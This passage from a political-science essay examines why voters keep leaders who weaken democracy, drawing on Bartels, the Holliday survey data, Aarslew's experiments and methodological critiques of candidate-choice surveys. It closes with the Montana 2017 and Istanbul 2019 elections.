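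Such people would be much more like the partisan voters in the other explanations than like Carol and her television. But the 0.38 probably overstates the link, because both sets of questions ask whether people agree with blunt statements, and the statements overlap in content. One set includes praise for leaders who "just take action", and the other for leaders who bend the rules "to get things done". The survey was also taken at a single time, during Donald Trump's presidency, so it can't show which attitude came first.

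### Telling indifference from distrust

Someone who stays at home while a government closes off public debate may not care how the government makes decisions, may be content as long as it seems honest, or may have given up on it. These three kinds of people would behave differently from one another if the government changed.

| Citizen | If officials prove honest | If she loses a right to object that she has never used |
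|---|---|---|
| Is indifferent to process | Carries on as before | Does not mind |
| Is a stealth democrat | Takes part less | Minds, because she wants it there in an emergency |
| Distrusts the present process | Takes part more | Minds, because she might use it if it worked |

To test this, researchers would have to change how honest a real institution appears and count who turns up, because people don't reliably predict their own civic participation. A city could invite residents to budget meetings and tell a random half of them about an outside audit that found no wrongdoing by the council. If that half attended more than the other, distrust had been keeping people away, and if it attended less, people had been coming mainly to keep an eye on the council.

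Researchers could also hold the result constant and vary only the procedure. They might tell everyone that the city is building the same bus line, but tell some people that residents debated it and others that an engineer decided alone. Anyone who cares only about results should be equally happy either way. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would predict that people mind the engineer's decision only when they learn that he owns land along the route.

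The closest thing to such evidence so far comes from a study in which Neblo and colleagues invited people to meet a member of Congress. People who trusted the government more were more willing to accept, whereas Theiss-Morse would expect people who trust the government to feel they can stay home. But the researchers did not assign trust at random, and people who trust the government may be more willing to accept its invitations.

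## The view that voters are more committed than the experiments suggest

The American political scientist Larry Bartels blames politicians for the weakening of democracy, whereas the explanations so far blame voters for trading democratic principles away, misjudging their own side or paying no attention. In *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), he argues that democracy weakened in Hungary and Poland because conventional conservative parties won elections and then used their power to entrench themselves, and that their voters had not asked for authoritarian rule. Other researchers go further, finding that most citizens oppose undemocratic acts and think less of their own party when it commits them.

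### Leaders who did not campaign against democracy

Bartels had made the case in a 2020 working paper of the same title. It used the European Social Survey, which questioned almost 350,000 people in 23 countries between 2002 and 2019. If public anger had caused backsliding, hostility to immigrants and distrust of politicians should have grown. Instead, Europeans' average warmth toward immigration rose slightly, from 5.3 to 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, while trust in politicians and satisfaction with democracy hardly changed.

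Hungary's Socialists lost more than half their support in 2010, after a recording leaked in which their prime minister admitted lying to voters. Bartels used a 2009 survey to study the people who felt close to Fidesz before it took power. They mostly held conservative views, and were not unusually unhappy with democracy, hostile to immigrants or opposed to the European Union. Fidesz had not campaigned for a new constitution, and parliament declared only after the election that voters had agreed to a "new social contract".

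Bartels calls what happened in Poland "illiberalism by surprise". Law and Justice won the 2015 election by promising child benefits and tax breaks. It put forward the moderate Beata Szydło for prime minister and kept its combative leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, out of view. Within two months, parliament had passed a law reorganizing the Constitutional Court.

The pattern extends beyond Europe. In *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding*, Carothers and Hartnett (2024) examined what the leaders responsible for backsliding in twelve countries had promised in the election that brought them to power. Only three had campaigned on systematically undemocratic promises: Rodrigo Duterte in the Philippines and Donald Trump in the United States, both in 2016, and Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil in 2018. Kais Saied, who seized power in Tunisia in 2021, had run two years earlier as a constitutional scholar who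 wanted to strengthen local government, against an opponent with close ties to the former dictator.

Politicians who hide such plans presumably expect to lose votes by revealing them, which is modest evidence that voters care. But some voters had warning signs. According to Carothers and Hartnett, Kaczyński had praised Orbán's way of governing, Nayib Bukele had ordered cyberattacks on critical newspapers when he was mayor of San Salvador, and Daniel Ortega had already led an authoritarian government in Nicaragua.

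Surprise also explains only a leader's first victory. By 2019 Hungarians had lived with Orbán's changes for nine years. Since 2009 their average satisfaction with the economy had risen by three points out of ten, their trust in parliament and politicians had nearly doubled, and they had even grown more satisfied with how democracy worked. Hungary was in a financial and political crisis in 2009, but Hungarians were also more content in 2019 than in the better years before the crisis. Bartels concludes that citizens care "much more about outcomes than about procedures".

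Bartels's conclusion supports the idea of a committed public less than the title of his book suggests. People who never asked for a weaker constitutional court may not mind getting one, and the contented Hungarians he describes look a lot like citizens who judge a government by what it delivers. FES, the foundation behind the seven-country experiment, also studied Hungary, where an undemocratic candidate lost 4.8 points on average but only 2.7 points among supporters of Fidesz and its ally. Those supporters punished violations less than supporters of any other European party in the comparison. They may have been this tolerant before 2010 or become so under Orbán.

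Politicians do not necessarily have worse principles than the public. Experiments in *Elitism versus Populism*, a study of American democracy, found little difference between politicians' undemocratic attitudes and the public's. Leaders may do most of the damage to democracy simply because they have the power to do it.

### What Bartels found among Republicans

Bartels's own research in the United States is hard to reconcile with the view that the public is innocent. In January 2020 he surveyed Republicans and Republican-leaning independents. He told the Niskanen Center that about half agreed that the traditional American way of life was disappearing so fast that "we may have to use force to save it", and about half agreed that strong leaders sometimes have to bend the rules. Almost three-quarters agreed that it is hard to trust election results when so many people will vote for anyone who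 offers a handout.

The best predictor of agreement with these statements was what Bartels calls ethnic antagonism, ahead of enthusiasm for Trump, party loyalty, conservatism and cynicism about politics. He measured it with questions such as whether Black Americans, immigrants and Latinos had too much political influence or got more than their fair share from the government.

The statements are vague enough that someone could agree that leaders "sometimes" bend rules without wanting a particular rule broken. Bartels acknowledged that the wording may have kept people from realizing they were choosing against democracy. He also surveyed only Republicans, so his survey cannot show whether Democrats would have answered differently on questions that touched their own frustrations.

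Still, Bartels's two findings are compatible. He thinks the immediate threat comes from leaders, but that leaders may be bolder when many of their supporters hold such views, though he doesn't claim to have shown this. Svolik and colleagues make a similar point about Europe, describing the illiberal right and non-voters as a "reservoir of tolerance for authoritarianism". When non-voters return to politics, they often join the illiberal right.

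### How many Americans endorse breaking the rules

More specific questions produce much less agreement. For *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (2024), Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans a week from September 2022 to October 2023 and kept the 45,095 who passed an attention check. Each statement named the respondent's own party. The statements are slightly shortened here.

| Statement | Agreed |
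|---|---|
| The government should be able to censor media that spend more time attacking my party than the other | 18.5% |
| When a candidate from my party questions an election result, others in the party should be more loyal to it than to election rules and the Constitution | 15.7% |
| My party's officials should sometimes consider ignoring decisions by judges whom the other party's presidents appointed | 12.2% |
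| My party should reduce the number of polling stations in areas that typically support the other party | 8.4% |

Support for political violence was lower still, from 3 percent for throwing rocks at peaceful protesters to 1.7 percent for murder. The two parties differed by at most about five percentage points on any statement. People also greatly overestimated their opponents' support for violations, in some cases by a factor of four or five.

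Few people supported these violations consistently. Among Democrats, 17.2 percent agreed with one of the four statements and 6 percent with two; among Republicans, the figures were 21.6 and 9 percent. Still, at least 23 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans endorsed some violation, though they disagreed about which. A party that breaks one rule at a time wouldn't need many supporters who approve of everything it has done.

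The level of support a study finds also depends on which violations it asks about. Holliday and colleagues left out a question about governing by executive order because they considered it a minor violation. Littvay and colleagues included executive orders among their sixteen violations and found more than twice as much support on average.

A larger problem is that Holliday and colleagues counted people who neither agreed nor disagreed with an undemocratic practice the same as people who strongly disagreed. The Conversation's *Why neutrality isn't neutral when it comes to democracy* describes research in which only people who explicitly opposed undemocratic practices punished candidates for them. Nearly two-thirds of Americans were neutral or supportive toward at least one practice. That share will rise with the number of practices listed, since almost anyone may be indifferent to one of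 them, but the finding about votes is a serious objection. If neutral people do not punish candidates, politicians need only worry about the people who object, and a low rate of agreement does not show how many do.

Holliday and colleagues also report that even "MAGA Republicans", who identify with Trump's movement, were at most ambivalent about putting party before the Constitution. The movement has looked less moderate in surveys that asked broader questions. In *The MAGA movement and political violence in 2024*, 28.1 percent of MAGA Republicans strongly agreed that having a strong leader was more important than having a democracy, compared with 11.9 percent of people who were neither Republicans nor MAGA supporters.

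### The gap between voters and their representatives

In January 2021, 139 of the 211 House Republicans who voted, or 66 percent, supported objections to the presidential election results. Only 19.8 percent of Republican voters in the survey put party loyalty above election rules and the Constitution. Holliday and colleagues consider this 46-point gap the real divide over democracy, far larger than the gap between the two parties' voters.

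The two figures measure slightly different things. A Republican who believed Democrats had stolen the election could reject party loyalty as a principle and still want her representative to object, because she thought he was defending the rules. Biased perception creates this problem for any survey about general principles.

A second test compares survey answers across districts, rather than comparing a vote in Congress with answers in a survey. If representatives who voted to overturn the result had been following local opinion, their constituents should have been more willing than people elsewhere to put party first. But they were 0.6 points less likely to agree with the statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey began more than a year and a half after the vote, so opinion could have changed, but the finding supports Bartels's claim that politicians can act without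 public demand.

Holliday and colleagues call this implication "ominous". If leaders do not need public support to weaken democracy, evidence that the public opposes it is only partly reassuring, especially as the same public keeps re-electing them.

### When one's own party cheats

Voters may react to undemocratic acts in ways that a choice between two candidates doesn't show, since a supporter can think much less of her party and still prefer it. Aarslew (2026), in *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments*, measured both feelings and votes in three experiments with about 8,800 Americans, and registered his hypotheses in advance.

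In the first experiment, respondents imagined a congressional election in their state and read that one party had won fairly, spread misinformation or committed fraud with mail-in ballots. Aarslew based the fraud scenario on a real dispute over absentee ballots in North Carolina. Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how supportive they would feel of each party, and said how they would vote if the same candidates ran again in two years.

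The second experiment replaced the ballot fraud with gerrymandering, the redrawing of electoral districts for a party's advantage. The text did not call the new map illegitimate. In the third experiment, the gerrymandering story came from either Fox News, which Republicans tend to trust, or MSNBC, which Democrats tend to trust. The table compares each kind of cheating by the respondent's own party with a fair win, and gives changes in feelings as percentages of the full scale.

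| What the respondent's own party did | Support felt for own party | Support felt for other party | Would vote for other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation or ballot fraud | −28 | +8 | +6.4 points |
| Gerrymandering, no news source | −4.4 | No clear change | +2 points |
| Gerrymandering, reported by a friendly outlet | −4 | No clear change | +3 points |
| Gerrymandering, reported by the other side's outlet | About −2, possibly zero | No clear change | No clear change |

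When a party cheated blatantly, its own supporters' feelings toward it fell by 2.8 points out of ten, and they felt warmer toward the other party. When the other party cheated, people disliked it more and felt closer to their own. Republicans and Democrats reacted alike. People who doubted the 2020 election result reacted as strongly to blatant cheating as everyone else, but less strongly to gerrymandering.

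Respondents also rated the elections as less fair when their own party had cheated. Aarslew argues that this rules out the idea that partisans simply ignore cheating or want to win by any means. The result shows that they can recognize a violation when a researcher states it as a fact. In the third experiment, which is closer to real life, the news source seemed to matter, but only its effect on votes was statistically significant. Almost a third of respondents couldn't remember which outlet they had read, which probably reduced any difference between outlets.

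The 28 and the 6.4 are not directly comparable, because a vote can only switch or stay while a feeling can move by any amount. The feelings question also invited a large reaction, because it asked how supportive people would feel "based on the text you just read" immediately after they had read about fraud. The answers reflect people's reactions to the story more than a lifelong attachment to a party.

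Some evidence suggests that the effect can last outside a survey. Aarslew cites research by Eady, Hjorth and Dinesen, who found a strong and lasting fall in the number of Republicans identifying with their party on Twitter after the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. But he also cites a 2025 YouGov poll in which 66 percent of Republicans approved of their party's plans to redraw districts for the 2026 elections and only 11 percent disapproved. Unlike the participants in his experiments, these Republicans had heard their leaders' reasons for the new maps.

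His results fit Graham and Svolik's model well. He gives better evidence that voters really dislike undemocratic acts, but the model he is qualifying already includes that dislike.

### Whether disapproval without defection restrains a leader

The obvious objection is that a reluctant vote counts as much as an enthusiastic one, so a leader elected by reluctant supporters has just as much power over courts and electoral maps.

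Suppose a party would win 52 to 48, with all its votes coming from its own partisans. If 6.4 percent of them switch to the other party because of ballot fraud, it loses by about 49 to 51. If only 2 percent switch because of gerrymandering, it still wins by about 51 to 49, and the new map may have gained it seats elsewhere. Gerrymandering, the milder violation, is therefore safer for the party, and unlike the fraud, it lasts into the next election.

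Disapproval could still hurt a leader if unhappy supporters stay home, although each abstention reduces his margin by only half as much as a switch to his rival. When Aarslew let people choose an independent candidate, most of those who abandoned their party chose the independent over the other party. In a two-party race, such a vote hurts the party no more than an abstention does. Aarslew's measure of punishment leaves these people out, so it somewhat understates what the party would lose.

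Donors can act on milder disapproval than voters can, because they can give less without giving anything to the other party. Aarslew measured feelings and voting intentions, not donations or volunteering, so his experiments cannot show whether disapproving donors would give less. The donors Carey and colleagues studied generally punished undemocratic candidates, but the choices were hypothetical. A leader can also replace lost donations if a smaller group of enthusiasts gives more.

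Primaries look more promising, since a voter can reject a candidate without abandoning the party. Holliday and colleagues found that the kinds of Republicans most likely to vote in primaries, such as older people and those who follow politics closely, were generally less willing than other Republicans to put party above the Constitution. This weakens the excuse politicians sometimes give for undemocratic acts, that their primary voters demand them. But these voters can restrain an incumbent only if a credible challenger runs and makes the violation an issue, because otherwise he has little reason to know that they disapprove or to fear it.

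Carothers and Hartnett report that undemocratic acts by Trump, Bolsonaro and Law and Justice hardly troubled their core supporters, but drove away less committed voters and helped bring opponents to the polls. These effects can matter in a close election, whatever core supporters privately feel.

Resentment might also build up over several terms, as Aarslew suggests, until a party's base is too weak to protect it. That requires the resentment to last until the next election. His respondents answered within minutes of reading about the cheating. Fidesz, however, changed the constitution in its first year in office and had three more years to give voters other reasons to support it.

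## Whether surveys and candidate-choice experiments measure real commitment

The four explanations of why voters keep leaders who weaken democracy rest on different kinds of evidence. The argument that voters knowingly trade away democratic principles relies mostly on choices between invented candidates, and the argument that their perceptions are biased relies mostly on how they judge particular acts. Researchers who think citizens care mainly about results use agree-or-disagree statements. Those who think the public is more committed than it looks use narrower statements and measures of feelings about parties. These researchers may therefore disagree about voters partly because they measure commitment differently.

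### Asking people about democracy directly

Social desirability bias is the tendency of survey respondents to give the answer that seems respectable. Researchers can look for it by comparing what people tell an interviewer with what they enter on a screen alone. If support for a principle is lower on the screen, some of the people who endorsed it to an interviewer did so to look good. The comparison misses people who also overstate their support in private because they want to think well of themselves.

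Graham and Svolik point out that even honest survey answers are of limited use because they involve no trade-off. A respondent can sincerely rate both democracy and lower taxes ten out of ten.

Respondents can also mean different things by "democracy", so liberals and majoritarians may both say they strongly support it. Researchers can ask about particular practices instead, as Holliday and colleagues did, but then the result depends on which practices they list.

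Some people endorse both democracy and rule by a strongman. Suppose 90 percent of a sample call democracy a good system, and 30 percent say the same of having a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament. Then at least 20 percent said both. A few may agree with whatever they read, while others may consider an elected strongman democratic. The rest may like both ideas and have never had to choose. A survey can force the choice by asking whether a strong leader matters more than democracy, but people can say yes to complain about gridlock, without having decided which court or election they would give up.

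### How careless answers inflate extreme attitudes

People who answer survey questions at random make rare opinions look common. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, give an extreme example in which nobody supports political violence, but 31 percent of respondents answer at random and four of the five possible answers count as support. The survey would report 24.8 percent support (0.31 × 0.8).

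The example is based on a widely used question that asked how much violence by the respondent's own party was justified "these days". Earlier researchers had counted every answer above "not at all" as support. The question also did not define "violence", so one person might have been thinking of a shove at a protest and another of a murder.

Westwood and colleagues ran four experiments with 4,904 people in 2021, using descriptions of specific crimes. In three of them, respondents read about an assault or a murder and judged the suspect. The researchers classified respondents who could not name the state where the crime happened as disengaged, and this group expressed more support for violence than the rest. Excluding them, the median estimate of support was 2.9 percent, compared with 18.5 percent in earlier work. Including them, under generous assumptions about their true views, the estimate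 was at most 6.86 percent.

Kalmoe and Mason (2022) defended their earlier question in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*. They replied that the state is a trivial detail in a 100-word passage, and that the critics' own appendix had mislabeled the states. Aggressive people are more likely both to miss such details and to favor violence, so excluding everyone who fails the test may throw out sincere answers. This objection is fair for the 2.9 percent figure but weaker for the 6.86 percent figure, which includes the people who failed. Both sides agree that wording matters a great deal. Across Kalmoe and Mason's own questions, the share of violent answers ranged from 1 percent, when people were asked about their own aggressive political behavior, to 80 percent, when they were asked about the violence of the American Revolution.

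Later surveys have also found that follow-up questions change the results. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from IDEA, a democracy institute at Ohio State University, describes a survey that used AI to probe people's answers. The survey found far less support for political violence than recent polls had, including one in which 24 percent said violence was sometimes justified. But answers to specific questions can still be worrying. According to Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence*, few people in another study endorsed physically harming the politician they most disliked, but nearly 20 percent supported sharing that politician's location online.

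Small errors add up over a long list of questions. In *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, 35.6 percent of respondents considered violence usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims. If each respondent had a 2 percent chance of marking violence as justified by mistake for each aim, independently of the others, about 33 percent would appear to justify it for at least one aim even if nobody held that view. Real careless answers come mostly from the same few people, so they would add less than that, but the 35.6 percent figure is still a poor guide to how many Americans favor violence.

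Careless answers make rare opinions look more common than they are and popular opinions look less common. Suppose 10 percent of respondents answer at random and two of the five options count as agreement. An opinion that 2 percent of attentive respondents hold will appear to have 5.8 percent support, while one that 85 percent of them hold will appear to have 80.5 percent. The same survey can therefore exaggerate support for closing the other side's polling stations and understate support for democracy.

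In a candidate-choice experiment, careless respondents make voters look more tolerant of undemocratic behavior than they are. People who pick at random split evenly between the candidates, whatever either has done. If they make up a fifth of the sample and an undemocratic candidate loses 15 points among everyone else, the measured loss will be 12.

### What an invented candidate leaves out

Respondents in candidate-choice experiments have never voted for the invented candidates or defended them to a relative, so rejecting them is easier than rejecting a politician they have followed for ten years. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much voters punish undemocratic behavior. *Udemokratisk adfærd fra den virkelige verden*, a six-country comparison of real and invented violations, supports this. One of the researchers, Frederiksen (2025), reported that 47.5 percent of people disapproved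 of the real violations and 63.7 percent of the invented ones. He added that invented scenarios heavily underestimate partisan bias, even with the party held constant. The 16-point gap is large, though differences between the acts might explain part of it, and the figures measure disapproval rather than votes.

Svolik and colleagues defend the use of hypothetical candidates because they let researchers test voters' commitment to democracy before anyone has attacked it. Researchers who study real violations can do so only after some have occurred.

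The violation is usually a single line in the candidate's profile, and respondents who skim past it can't punish it, which makes the measured penalty too small. But the line is also perhaps a tenth of everything they will ever know about the candidate, which makes the penalty too large. Outside the experiment, voters would hear about a new rule on polling stations amid months of news about prices and scandals. For voters who hardly follow politics, this extra prominence probably distorts the result more than skimming does.

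In real politics, people also argue about whether an act is undemocratic. Graham and Svolik note that supporters of strict voter-identification laws say they are preventing fraud, and that a party that redraws districts may claim to be correcting an unfair map. Their respondents heard no such defenses, which should make the measured penalty too large, but also no attack advertisements or court rulings, which should make it too small. For committed supporters, who hear mostly from their own side, the missing defenses probably matter more than the missing criticism. The evidence that such defenses work is mixed. Excuses from a spokesperson had little or no effect in Bor and Mazepus's experiments, yet most Republicans approved of their party's redistricting in 2025, after months of hearing their leaders justify it.

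Most of these experiments make respondents choose one of two candidates. If an unhappy supporter who would have stayed home in a real election picks the rival, the experiment overstates the damage, because a candidate loses more from a switch than from an abstention. If she sticks with her own candidate, the experiment records no damage. The penalty Graham and Svolik measured grew slightly when they counted only people who said they would vote, so the forced choice may have hidden some of the loss. Samples also include people who never vote, and in Europe these people were unusually lenient, which lowers the average penalty.

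The average also gives subtle acts the same weight as grave ones. A two-seat gerrymander and the prosecution of journalists each count as one undemocratic position, so a researcher who adds milder acts to the list will find a more tolerant public. Experiments also probably overstate how much voters punish subtle acts, because the candidate profiles make the purpose of those acts unusually clear. In one profile, a candidate backed a map giving his party ten extra seats "despite a decline in the polls." Hungarians, by contrast, got their new map along with a popular cut in the number of politicians. The experiments provide much less evidence about the gravest acts, since none of Graham and Svolik's candidates proposed canceling an election or refused to leave office.

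### What an average can hide

The average vote loss from an undemocratic act does not show how many voters dislike it. Imagine 100 voters and a candidate who says he will ignore court rulings. Sixty voters mildly like the idea but choose by party, and consider the courts only when both candidates belong to the same party. The other 40 object so strongly that they always vote against him. His rival belongs to his own party in half the pairs and to the other party in the rest. The computer assigns the parties at random, so each group splits evenly when both candidates take neutral positions.

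| Voters | Votes if he is neutral | Ignores courts, rival from same party | Ignores courts, rival from other party | Average if he ignores courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 who mildly approve | 30 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| 40 who strongly object | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 45 |

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that an average effect can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even when every respondent chooses rationally. For example, if 60 percent of voters like a candidate ignoring the courts, but the issue always decides the votes of those who object, an experiment could still show that ignoring the courts lowers a candidate's support by 5 points. A careless reader would wrongly conclude that most voters oppose it.

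*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* replies that the average is still meaningful because it measures an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, however varied or intense voters' preferences are. Both sides are right about the example. The candidate does lose 5 points on average, which matters to a politician deciding whether to ignore the courts, but that average doesn't show how many citizens value an independent judiciary.

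The average in the American data probably doesn't hide a majority in favor of undemocratic acts, because respondents had rated those acts as undemocratic beforehand. It more plausibly hides a minority who do most of the punishing. If 23.4 percent of voters always rejected the undemocratic candidate and everyone else ignored his undemocratic position, his support would fall from 50 to 38.3 percent, the same drop as in Graham and Svolik's experiment. Voters can't divide quite that sharply, since people punished him less when they had more to lose, but the average alone could not rule it out. Asking each person to judge many candidates, as Wunsch and colleagues did in Poland, helps show how voters differ.

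The table's average also depends on how often each kind of contest occurs. The candidate gains 10 votes against a rival from his own party and loses 20 against one from the other, so the average is a 5-point loss only if the two contests are equally common. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88 percent of the political science articles they reviewed from 2014 to 2018 gave all values of each attribute the same chance of appearing. That design produces as many Republican candidates who want to raise taxes as who want to cut them.

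Suppose a candidate who takes an undemocratic position loses 16 points when voters prefer one candidate's party but the other's tax policy, and 4 points when they prefer the same candidate on both. If an experiment uses equal numbers of each kind of pair, the average loss in the experiment is 10 points. If only one real contest in ten is of the first kind, the average loss in real contests is 5.2 points.

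Weighting the invented candidates in an experiment to resemble real ones can change its conclusion. De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment that had found almost no effect of a candidate's gender in races for Congress. When they weighted the candidates to resemble actual members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats, two effects that had canceled out in the original analysis.

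Researchers can generate realistic candidates from the start or reweight the results afterwards, though reweighting gives less precise estimates. Graham and Svolik used a cruder version of this correction, dropping the unrealistic pairs, and their figure fell from 11.7 to 3.5 points. But it is hard to know which candidates are realistic when the experiment involves undemocratic acts. Members of Congress have voting records on taxes, but nobody has a reliable count of which kinds of candidates would close polling stations if they thought they could get away with it.

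### Comparing hypothetical choices with real ones

The best test of the method comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to hold referendums on individual foreigners' citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet giving the applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and degree of integration, and then voted in secret. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used thousands of these decisions to estimate how much each characteristic had mattered. In 2014, more than ten years after the referendums ended, they showed similar invented applicants to 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities.

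Each respondent saw one of five survey designs. A separate group of students and staff at a Zurich university saw only the forced-choice design. Each error in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a characteristic's effect in the survey and its effect in the referendums.

| Design | Average error | Largest error | Accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 56% |
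| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | – |
| Two applicants in paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one (university group) | 7 | 28 | – |

In the referendums, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 points more likely to be rejected than similar Dutch applicants. The best survey design reproduced this gap almost exactly, even though respondents had reason to hide such a bias. The design that described one applicant in a paragraph looked most like the real leaflet but did not reproduce the gap. Hainmueller and colleagues think people paid more attention when they had two applicants to compare. Origin also had smaller effects in the designs where more respondents accepted every applicant, which is what we would expect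 if carelessness shrinks effects.

Even the best design predicted that voters would reject about 21 percent of applicants overall, when they had actually rejected 37 percent.

Candidate-choice experiments mostly use the design in the second row. Its average error of 4 points is tolerable for an effect of 15 points or more, but it exceeds the entire 3.5-point penalty in Graham and Svolik's realistic contests. The design might be more accurate for elections, where voters do choose between candidates. It might also be less accurate, because Swiss voters knew little about most applicants beyond the leaflet and had no party to defend, which may have made their decision unusually easy to imitate with a short survey profile.

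In a German study, survey answers predicted behavior much less well. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications for apprenticeships to real employers and recorded who got an invitation. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to assess nearly identical applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it. A Turkish name reduced the chance of a real invitation by 7 points but made no difference in the survey. Having attended college without getting a degree had no clear effect on real invitations but lowered applicants' assessments in the survey by 5 points.

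Dishonesty would explain the first result but not the second, because employers had no reason to hide their views on unfinished degrees. The effects in the German survey were also no closer to the real ones when Forster and Neugebauer looked only at employers who were less prone to giving socially desirable answers, or who took more time. The survey did come close on the overall level, with 59 percent of applicants invited compared with 54 percent in reality, whereas the Swiss survey got the level wrong despite getting the effects right.

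Voting may be easier to predict than hiring. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) notes that stated intentions should match behavior better when people control their actions and face little personal risk from them. A secret ballot meets both conditions, while inviting someone to an interview takes a firm's time and money. This reason for optimism is theoretical and would still need to be tested.

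Graham and Svolik's study of Montana's 2017 special election for the US House comes closest to testing whether voters punish undemocratic behavior in practice. One of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist on the eve of the vote, after absentee voters had cast their ballots. They compared how absentee and election-day votes shifted in each precinct. In moderate precincts, some election-day voters crossed party lines to punish the candidate, but in heavily partisan precincts, voters generally stayed loyal to their party.

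The Montana result matches the pattern in Graham and Svolik's experiment, but it doesn't confirm the size of the penalty, because they did not ask the same Montanans to choose between comparable invented candidates. Some voters may also have objected to the assault as a violent crime, without thinking about press freedom.

### Which findings hold up

The safest finding is that undemocratic positions reduce a candidate's support on average. This holds in many countries, whether respondents choose between candidates or rate them on a scale, and most of the faults described above would change the size of this effect but not its direction. The exception is an act whose meaning the parties dispute, such as a voter-identification law, where an average can hide approval among one party's supporters.

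Large differences between effects are also fairly credible. Party usually matters more than an undemocratic position, and voters punish undemocratic candidates less when defecting would mean giving up more, a pattern that also appeared in Montana. Small differences are less credible. The gap between a 10.2-point and a 10.6-point penalty could easily come from the wording. Even a clear effect in a survey may be absent from real decisions, as the case of the German employers suggests.

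The experiments cannot forecast a candidate's vote share, which weakens both Scoggins's reassuring conclusion about long-standing democracies and the claim that only 3.5 percent of voters would defect in a realistic contest. A well-known politician with a loyal following probably loses less support than the surveys suggest, since people treated real violations much more leniently than hypothetical ones.

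This evidence affects the four explanations differently. The main prediction of the knowing-trade explanation, that voters penalize undemocratic candidates less as the stakes rise, still holds, but the size of the penalty can't be estimated precisely. Research on careless survey answers gives some support to the view that voters are more committed than they seem, because approval of extreme acts is often lower than polls report. That view is weakened, however, because people who condemn an invented politician may excuse a real one they support.

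### A study closer to real votes

A better study would start with a real race, perhaps for a state legislature, in which a candidate has taken an undemocratic position that few voters have heard of. Before the election, researchers would run a candidate-choice experiment in the district, with invented candidates who resemble the two on the ballot and an option to stay home. They would publish their prediction of how many votes the real candidate would lose among people who learn about the position.

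They would then mail an accurate description of the position to every household in a random half of the precincts, and a leaflet on a harmless topic to households in the other half. Because ballots are secret, they would compare public precinct results to measure the effect of the mailing. If the experiment predicted a loss of 9 points and a third of voters read the description, the candidate should do about 3 points worse in the precincts that received it. A second survey could check how many people had read the description and whether they now judged the position more harshly.

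The study would have to cover many races, because a 3-point difference is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between precincts. It would also have to include close races, where supporters have the most to lose by defecting. In those races, even a truthful leaflet could change who wins.

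## What voters did when norm-violating candidates stood for election

Nobody has yet mailed voters in randomly chosen precincts an accurate account of a real candidate's undemocratic position to see how many stop supporting him. But the timing of events in Montana in 2017 and Istanbul in 2019 let researchers make a fairly similar comparison. National elections rarely allow such a comparison, and their results are much harder to trace to a single motive.

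### Montana, 2017

On the eve of Montana's special election for its only US House seat, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted Ben Jacobs, a reporter for *The Guardian* who had repeatedly asked him about health care. The state's three major newspapers withdrew their endorsements the next morning. Most voters could no longer react, because about 73 percent of the ballots were absentee and officials had received more than nine-tenths of those before the assault.

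Graham and Svolik compared the change in the absentee vote since November 2016 with the change in the election-day vote, because the two groups of voters differ in ways that would distort a direct comparison. To take invented figures, suppose Republican support fell by 5 points among absentee voters and by 8.6 points among election-day voters. The absentee voters show what would have happened without the assault, so the extra 3.6 points are its effect. Graham and Svolik's actual estimate of the effect was also 3.6 points. Their data came from 87 precincts in the five counties that had counted the two kinds of ballots separately in both years.

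Gianforte won 50.2 percent to 44.1 percent. If the absentee voters had known about the assault and reacted as strongly as the election-day voters did, he would probably still have won, with about 50.6 percent of the two-party vote.

The loss was largest in evenly divided precincts and shrank as precincts became more Republican, as expected if voters knowingly traded democratic principles for party. But biased perception could produce the same pattern if people in the most Republican precincts were more likely to believe that the reporter had provoked the candidate. Precinct totals don't show what voters thought had happened. The sample also had only nine precincts where Republicans had won less than half the vote in 2016, so it can't show how Democratic strongholds would treat a Democrat who did the same.

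### Istanbul, 2019

In March 2019 Turkey's governing party, the AKP, lost the race for mayor of Istanbul by 13,729 votes out of almost 8.9 million. It alleged irregularities, and on 6 May the electoral commission voted 7 to 4 to annul the result, with its chief justice dissenting. The most serious irregularity was that people other than civil servants had chaired the committees at 754 of the city's 31,186 ballot boxes, in breach of a minor rule that officials often ignored. The same committees had counted the votes for district mayors and councils, in which the AKP had done better, and the commission let those results stand. On 23 June the AKP's Binali Yıldırım ran again against Ekrem İmamoğlu of the CHP, the main opposition party, and lost by 806,014 votes.

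The same electorate voted twice within three months on the same two main candidates, once before and once after the AKP tried to overturn its defeat. In *Voting Against Autocracy*, Svolik (2023) uses the two votes to study how voters punish a party. Some AKP voters may switch to the CHP, some people who stayed home in March may come out to vote against the AKP, which he calls backlash, and some AKP voters may stay home, which he calls disengagement.

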